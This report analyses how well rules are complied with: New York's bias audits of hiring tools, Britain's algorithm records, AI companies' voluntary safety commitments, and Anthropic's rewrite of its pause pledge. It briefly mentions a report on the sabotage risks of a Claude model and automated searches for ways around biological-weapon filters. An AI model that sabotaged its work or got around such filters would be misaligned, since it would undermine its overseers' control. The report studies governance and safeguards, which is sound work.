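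An employer with a tool in scope has three duties:

1. Every year, it must hire an independent auditor to compare how the tool treats applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities.
2. It must post a summary of the latest audit on its website, where job seekers can easily find it.
3. It must tell candidates that a tool will assess them and what the tool looks at. The notice also has to explain how to ask for a different process, although the employer can usually refuse.

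Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $547,500. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not define a violation, which could be one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement.

The audit needs very little calculation. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Each group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate, which gives 1 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median as its rate.

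US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it doesn't stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 if the employer publishes the number.

Collecting the data is harder than calculating the impact ratio, because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose the employer in the example also had 20 applicants of unknown sex, none of whom advanced. If all 20 were women, the true rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would drop from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule.

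### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

Soon after the law took effect, a search found five companies that had published audit results, as Fleischer-Black reports in *NYC AI Audit Law*. Wright and colleagues made the first systematic count about five months after the law took effect. They had 155 students act as job seekers and check the websites of 391 employers, of which 18 (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) had posted a notice. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives smaller figures for the same research, 14 audits among 267 employers, but the rate is also 5%.

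Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their hiring tool, and nobody outside can check the decision. Wright and colleagues therefore don't conclude that 95% of employers broke the law. They call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an investigator finds no evidence of compliance but can't call that a breach, since the rule may not apply. Each of these employers is either complying or not, but the public can't tell which.

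The study lists seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The employer may have no such tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have done the audit and kept the results private. It may have notified candidates by email or post, or put the documents somewhere the students didn't look.

The compliance rate depends heavily on how many of the 391 employers used a tool the law covers. If a tenth of them did, then 18 of about 39 published an audit, a rate of 46%. If half of them did, the rate was 9%. Both rates assume that the law covered all 18 publishers, though some may have published out of caution. Wright and colleagues found no reliable source on how many employers use such tools, though surveys suggest that AI in recruitment is widespread. A forecaster can use 5% as the share of all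 391 employers that published an audit, but not as the compliance rate among those the law covers.

### What a longer search found

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the results. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report they cite.

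That contrast somewhat exaggerates the problem. Some tracking software only stores and sorts applications, which the law doesn't cover, and some of these companies may do little hiring in New York. But 2% is about ten of the 500 companies, and it seems unlikely that so few let software weigh heavily in a New York hiring decision.

The search was slow partly because the city keeps no public register of audits. Employers post them in different formats on careers pages, in privacy policies and elsewhere. Some later replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy. Job seekers have far less time to search than the researchers did, although the law depends on them to use the information when deciding where to apply.

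Many of the published audits also lacked demographic data, pooled data in ways readers could not follow, or used measures that did not match how employers used the tools. An employer could post such an audit and still meet the letter of the law, so the worst of them were close to paper compliance.

### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. The department had examined 32 companies and identified one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 problems.

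The 17 are potential violations, not companies. One company could account for several of them, so the count does not show that 17 of the 32 companies, or 53%, broke the law. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concern the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The 32 companies were also unusually compliant. The department took their names from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of companies that had already posted audits, so neither count covers employers that posted nothing.

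The comparison measures how closely each set of reviewers looked. DLA Piper reports that the city's reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Treating the department's result as the rate of proper use would give a figure of about 97%. The gap between the two reviews resembles the one at Brown's hospital, where the patient notes showed perfect use of the surgical checklist but observers saw hardly any.

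The department mostly waited for complaints, and it received very few. State auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Better call handling would have a limited effect, because applicants who never get a notice have no reason to suspect that the employer used an automated tool. Wright and colleagues understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt, citing the state's review, report that it could do so and rarely did.

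The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions, staff training and closer reviews of published audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all of the 17 potential violations. These steps were the most likely to catch employers that had published no audit, which reviews of published audits would miss.

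Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani expanded the department's budget and staff, and it now has a research and analytics division. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing, subscriptions and worker protections, so the new staff may spend much of their time on other laws. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still discussed what would happen "if" the department carried out the recommendations.

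### Why so few employers published

One possible explanation that doesn't involve breaking the law is that it covers few tools. An employer can keep its software and fall outside the law's definition by giving the software's score slightly less weight. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers had avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Those employers changed their behaviour because of the law, but a count of published audits doesn't distinguish them from employers that ignored it.

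Lawyers may also have advised employers against publishing. An audit with a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish one. Wright and colleagues suggested that company lawyers may see non-compliance as the safer choice. The published audits partly support this explanation. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the Wright study's audits were above 0.8, while other research cited by Wright and colleagues suggests that many hiring tools fall below 0.8. If so, employers published good results and withheld bad ones.

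The 96% figure is less striking than it looks because the group with the highest selection rate in any comparison has a ratio of 1 by definition. A table comparing men and women would therefore have half its ratios above 0.8 even if one group's result were poor. Employers careful enough to publish may also have chosen better tools.

Some employers, especially smaller ones, probably published no audit because they did not know about the law. The state's review found that the city had done very little to publicise it. Ignorance of the law is a poor explanation for Fortune 500 companies, which have legal departments. Auditing was a new industry, so a shortage of auditors could plausibly explain missing audits in the first few months, but not over the sixteen months that Gerchick and colleagues covered.

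Weak enforcement strengthens all the other reasons not to publish an audit. An employer that puts its chance of a full year's maximum fine at 1% faces an expected cost of $5,475, which is small compared with the cost of a discrimination lawsuit. It would also have little reason to check whether the law covered its tool. But weak enforcement can't fully explain why few audits were published, because some employers published without any pressure and others gave up their tools.

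Few audits were published, most likely because employers had wide freedom to decide that the law did not apply to them, a legal reason to do so, and almost no risk of being challenged. It is unknown how many of them decided correctly. The department could estimate this by asking a random sample of employers, including those with no published audit, which tools they use and how much weight they give the results.

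Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, gives employers a different incentive. Although Cunningham and Witt describe it as derived from laws such as New York's, it requires notices to applicants and employees but no bias audit. Courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so testing could help an employer in court. In New York, by contrast, publishing the results mainly creates a risk for the employer. However, under Connecticut's law the public may see no test results.

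### Algorithm records in British government

The British government has tried imposing a similar duty on its own departments. Public bodies use a template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to describe an algorithmic tool, including how it affects decisions, how people oversee it and what risks it carries. They then publish the record in a central online collection, a kind of collection New York lacks.

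The UK government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 as a voluntary measure and got very few records. It made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them from the previous twelve months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), so only six dated from the first two and a half years. The total was 125 in April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

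Getting departments to publish these records took more than the mandate. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records. Her team drew up a plan for working with the departments, and the government set a deadline. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every in-scope tool they had identified as of March that year.

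The government also has leverage over departments that the city lacks over employers. No law backs the duty, but a team that requests money for a tool in scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Like GitHub's requirement, this ties the duty to something the team needs. However, a team might commit to publishing a record and then not do it, and a team that pays for a tool without a separate budget request may never face the check.

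Even here, the compliance rate is uncertain. According to the same ministerial answer, from February 2026, no single reporting system counts every AI tool in use across government. The departments met their target for the tools they had identified, but an overlooked tool would not have counted against them, so the 125 records could cover nearly all the tools in scope or a small part of them. Null compliance is less of a worry than in New York, because ministers can order a department to search its own systems and a record is less likely to become evidence in a lawsuit.

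The rise from six records to 125 is still the clearest evidence in either case that a duty changed what deployers published. Some of the rise must come from departments using more algorithms, and the engagement plan, the deadline and the funding rule came too close together to separate their effects. A forecaster could expect a publication duty to work better where one office keeps the list, controls the money and chases missing entries. For private employers under a law like New York's, a better starting estimate is that about one in twenty will visibly comply in the first months, and that few more will unless the regulator starts asking the others why they haven't.

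## Voluntary commitments by AI companies to governments

Ministers can enforce a publication duty on their own departments, but the leading AI developers' much broader promises to governments in 2023 and 2024 were voluntary.

### Two sets of promises

In July 2023 seven American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the announcement in an archive of AI policy documents, lists them:

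1. Test models for security and other risks before release, partly with outside experts. This kind of testing is called red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with other companies, governments and researchers.
3. Protect unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters) from hackers and insiders.
4. Help outsiders to find and report weaknesses.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognise AI-generated content.
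6. Report publicly what the models can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that the commitments did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The July 2023 version also covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, so, read literally, it required very little of a company that never built such a model.

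The second set came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. If it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. Companies also promised to give staff the responsibility and resources to carry out the commitments, and to report publicly on progress unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

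MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul commitments just before the Paris summit, bringing the total to 20 companies. These commitments are easier to check than most of the White House ones because they call for a specific document by a deadline.

### Scoring the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the commitments. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only documents the companies had released by 31 December 2024. A company got one point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

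One indicator was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who might steal a model's weights. Anthropic got the point because its published safety policy mentioned an insider risk programme. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to other firms but got zero, because nothing it had published showed that it applied this to its own AI systems. OpenAI also got zero, because the researchers found no evidence that it had such a programme. Palantir got the point by default, because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models.

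The average score across all indicators was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The paper's detailed table gives 23% and ten zeros because it includes the points Palantir received by default. Without Palantir, the average is 18%.

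### What the scores leave out

A company that kept a promise but published no evidence scored zero. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a zero does not show a breach, as with the New York employers that posted no audit. Silence about security is especially reasonable, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help attackers. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights from rivals. Anthropic got zero for limiting access to its weights because its policy described access controls without saying specifically that they covered weights, though it is very unlikely that every employee was free to copy them.

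The promise to protect model weights also mattered less to Meta and Stability AI after release, because they let anyone download their main models. The 17% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many companies protect their weights.

Undisclosed work probably doesn't explain all the low scores. Wang and colleagues describe a survey in which *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done in the first year. Six replied, and they had good reason to mention whatever they had done. The magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reporting, which largely agrees with the study.

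The scores can also be too generous. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on AI safety, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 also got a point for describing what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. Nobody scored the same companies before they signed, so the study cannot show how much the commitments changed their behaviour.

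Eight companies made no image or audio models and got full marks for watermarking by default, which accounts for 32 of the 256 points awarded in the study. Leaving out those points, Palantir's three for weight security, and the corresponding indicators lowers the average only from 53% to 50%.

The wording of the commitments also made scoring difficult. For example, it was unclear what counted as protecting children. Meta got that point for its work with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The two scorers agreed on 76% of the scores before discussing their differences, compared with about half if they had guessed at random.

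### Cheap promises and costly ones

The study did not measure how demanding each promise was, but most commitments contain some steps that are clearly more demanding than others. Comparing steps within a commitment therefore gives a rough test of whether companies kept the easier promises more often. The table shows how many companies earned each point.

| Commitment | Easier step | Companies out of 16 | Harder step | Companies out of 16 |
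|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Describe the model's abilities | 16 | Publish safety evaluations | 5 |
| Information sharing | Join a forum | 16 | Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-teaming | Have outsiders test models | 8 | Test for every risk listed in the commitment | 2 |
| Reporting of flaws | Add AI to an existing reward scheme | 7 | Set up rewards for finding flaws in AI | 4 |
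| Societal risks | Advance AI safety research | 12 | Give the trust and safety team authority or resources | 2 |

More companies took the easier step in every row. The public reporting row is the best evidence, because companies had promised to publish, and not doing so is a failure to comply. But the researchers scored strictly. Microsoft and Nvidia published safety evaluations but got zero because the evaluations didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Counting these two companies would raise the total from five to seven, still far below 16.

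Cost only partly explains which commitments companies kept. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although a modest programme would have cost these companies almost nothing. Watermarking takes engineering work, yet six of the eight companies that made image or audio models got full marks. All six help run a coalition that sets a technical standard for labelling content, which spreads the work and makes labelling less likely to put any one of them at a disadvantage.

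The benefit to the company probably matters too. Describing a model's abilities advertises it, while publishing a worrying test result could deter customers. The study can't separate the effect of ease from the effect of benefit, because the easy steps were often also the ones that benefited the company.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, also scored much higher on keeping their promises, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other companies. About five points of that gap come from two indicators that companies could satisfy by being members of the Forum.

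Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the gap arose because the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. Early volunteers are a poor reference class for companies that sign later, since a forecaster who had used the first group's average to predict the second's would have been 24 points too high.

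### Who published a safety framework

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a safety framework, according to a comparison of the signatories with the list in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the AI evaluation organisation METR. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also counted 12 companies with frameworks.

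| Signed | Published a framework | No framework on METR's list |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | 01.ai, MiniMax |

Nine of the 11 American signatories had published one, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. None of the three Chinese signatories had. A few of the companies without one may have thought the promise did not apply to them, because the commitments define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Even so, a signatory that thought this could have been expected to say so.

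The Seoul promise probably led some companies to write a framework. METR's first review, published in August 2024 before the Seoul deadline, covered three policies, and its December 2025 edition covered twelve. Some of the increase may have come from companies preparing for laws that would require such documents, and Anthropic and others had published theirs before the Seoul summit.

Some of the published frameworks also left out parts that the companies had promised. Of the twelve companies, nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six did all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A forecaster could therefore start from a probability of about 60% that a company will keep a dated promise to publish a document, and about 30% that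 it will publish one that contains the most demanding parts it promised. Both figures come from companies that volunteered, and neither measures whether a company would follow its framework when that became expensive.

### The 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a more recent assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. It gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas and covering topics from testing and safety frameworks to whistleblower protection and military use. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0.

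| Company | Overall grade | Score | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D− | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No |
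| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Yes | No |

Two years after the AI Seoul Summit, Z.ai and Mistral still had no safety framework, although they had promised one there. DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no such promise. xAI had published a framework, but reviewers found it inadequate because it had no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development.

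Anthropic and Meta said they had put most of their frameworks into practice, while the index lists those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. The institute could not check what companies told it. It did not try to grade the protection of model weights, the promise on which companies scored worst in the White House study, because companies rarely disclose enough for outsiders to assess it.

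These grades reflect the reviewers' own view of adequate safety rather than compliance rates, so a company could keep every promise and still get a low grade. Two of the 37 indicators also reward cooperation with the institute. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other records whether it endorsed a statement, associated with the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

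The reviewers' views probably also lowered the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had warned a UN conference about AI that same week. A panel less worried about catastrophe might have given most companies higher grades, particularly for existential safety, where none scored above a D+.

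The ranking is more trustworthy than the grades because the White House study, done by different researchers with a different method and earlier evidence, also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google close together, with Meta some way behind. That study did not score the other five companies, so it can't be used to check the bottom of the table.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own. It argued that businesses that download an open model can add the safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This is a fair objection to some indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it. Preventing this is very hard when anyone can download the weights.

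Mistral's release of open-weight models does not explain its missing framework. Mistral promised one at Seoul, and Meta published its own while releasing open-weight models. An open-weight developer arguably needs a framework more than a closed-weight developer does, because it cannot recall a dangerous model.

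## Anthropic's pledge to pause, and its withdrawal

Publishing a safety framework is easy for a company, but following it can mean stopping work while rivals carry on. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. It rewrote the framework in February 2026, before the most demanding duties came due, and explained its reasons in unusual detail.

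### The if-then design

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of the policy, said it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models they would cover.

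This design implied a promise to pause, because a company that could not build the safeguards in time would have to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how an escape clause in a footnote changed. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act. From that point all of the commitments were conditional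 in principle, though many readers took them as binding.

The ASL-3 requirements took effect in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model posed little risk of helping to make weapons. It added filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and it tightened security. Anthropic says it did this "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but gives no figure. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), engineers had to build the filters into live products, staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and partners that offered Claude had to run the same filters. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something like the policy, but he is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

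So the pledge did change Anthropic's behaviour when the target was achievable, but the company also relaxed some duties as they fell due. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that the next version of the policy allowed six months. In the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic had reasons for both changes. Rushing made the tests worse, and Karnofsky thinks it was unrealistic to secure weights against skilled employees with authorised access in the time available. Still, an auditor who compared the company's conduct with the current policy would have found good compliance even though the rules were getting easier to meet.

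### What version 3.0 kept and what it dropped

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

| Duty | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Pausing if Anthropic can't keep risks acceptable | Implied, with an escape clause | Required in two situations that depend on rivals |
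| Protecting model weights from theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A case that risks are acceptable once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Required | Dropped, with a similar recommendation to the industry at a higher threshold |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, mostly undefined | Specific public goals that are not binding |
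| Reports on overall risk | No regular duty | Every three to six months |
| An officer in charge of the policy, and a way for staff to report breaches | Required | Required |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the two situations in which the company would still delay. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it defines as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

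Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, when a company would lose the most by keeping a promise to pause. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, but not necessarily to delay in order to do so.

Anthropic has had some success with its non-binding goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met one almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, and compared the results with those of outsiders paid to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but it had stated only moderate confidence beforehand, so the goal was not a formality.

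### Rivals, ambiguous tests and slow governments

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

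The tests were also less decisive than Anthropic had hoped. In its 2023 plan, Anthropic assumed that a model would visibly cross a threshold and that the company could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. Nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a large laboratory trial, the company still had no compelling evidence either way. Meanwhile, governments moved slowly, and US policy shifted towards competitiveness.

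Some of the higher duties may also have been impossible for any single company to meet. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security that can stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the company's model weights from state-backed attackers in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much.

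The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he had a large part in making them, and outsiders have no independent way to check. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job, but conceded that this ability was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. That threshold required only a written case, not a pause, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. At the higher thresholds, the same kind of subjective judgement would have decided whether the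 company had to stop.

New York's employers were in a similar position when they decided for themselves whether the city's law covered their hiring software. Version 3.0 reduces the problem because a finding of high risk no longer stops the company's work, but Anthropic still judges when its remaining duties apply. It must get an outside review only if a model is highly capable and the public report leaves out a great deal, and people at Anthropic decide whether each condition is met. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request a review.

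### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that the escape clause was there from the start. He concedes that Anthropic is responsible for giving many people the impression that the policy was a binding promise.

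The escape clause is a weaker defence than it looks, because Anthropic did not use it. Version 3.0 says that the situation Anthropic fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore rewrote the pledge before the condition for an exception had been met. Karnofsky preferred this because he thought that invoking the clause later would have taught other companies that they could scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient, and he doubted that it would have alarmed anyone into acting. He may be right, but the clause did not authorise the change. Anthropic kept to the letter of a policy that it was free to amend, but people who had relied on its summary lost a commitment they thought they had.

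Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0 but became more positive about it. They set out three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and pause, which in the company's view would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause when a pause came due, which would give it an incentive to claim that its models added little to the risk. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer more transparency. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

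They still object that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a report that admits to high risk and justifies carrying on will not get the same reaction. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They worried that other companies would weaken their own pledges without adding any transparency.

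OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. They did not necessarily copy Anthropic, since all four companies faced the same competition. These are four of the six companies that had a full set of thresholds and halting conditions in METR's comparison. A forecaster could therefore start from a chance of about two in three that a company that explicitly promises to halt will weaken the promise within three years. The estimate is rough because six companies is a small sample and they watch one another closely.

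### A race between two companies

Game theory helps show when Anthropic's argument about competition holds. Suppose two companies each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard or cut it. The payoffs below are invented and measure only what each outcome is worth to the company, not the harm to anyone else. The two columns differ only in the payoff to a company that cuts its safeguard while its rival keeps one.

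| Company | Rival | Payoff if a lone cutter gains customers | Payoff if a lone cutter loses customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Keeps | 3 | 3 |
| Cuts | Keeps | 4 | 2 |
| Keeps | Cuts | 1 | 1 |
| Cuts | Cuts | 2 | 2 |

If a company can gain customers by being the only one to cut its safeguard, it does better by cutting whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps its safeguard, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival cuts. In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies cut and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if both kept their safeguards. A company that promises to keep its safeguard regardless gets 1 while its rival gets 4, which is roughly Anthropic's case against a unilateral pause.

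If a company loses customers when it alone cuts a safeguard, its best choice depends on what its rival does. Cutting always has a payoff of 2, while keeping the safeguard has a payoff of 3 if the rival keeps its own and 1 if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps its safeguard, keeping is better when 3*p* + (1 − *p*) > 2, which means *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It is stable for both companies to keep their safeguards or for both to cut them, once each expects that outcome.

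More rivals make that confidence harder to reach. Suppose a company has five independent rivals and gets the payoff of 3 only if all of them keep their safeguards. If each is 80% likely to do so, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the company should cut its own safeguards. Keeping them becomes the better choice only if each rival is at least about 87% likely to keep its own.

A conditional promise can work even in the prisoner's dilemma. If one company can bind itself to copy its rival, the rival gets a payoff of 3 for keeping the safeguard and 2 for cutting it, so it keeps the safeguard. In theory, Anthropic's move from an unconditional pledge to a conditional one was therefore an improvement. But the promise works only if rivals can observe it and believe it will last. Anthropic can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, and it promises to match rivals' caution only if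 every rival with a highly capable model is careful.

Companies may also be able to change these incentives. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, a company that drops a safeguard on its own loses talent, which makes dropping it less attractive. His account is the only evidence for this, and the approach probably works better for practices that rivals can adopt with little sacrifice than for a long pause.

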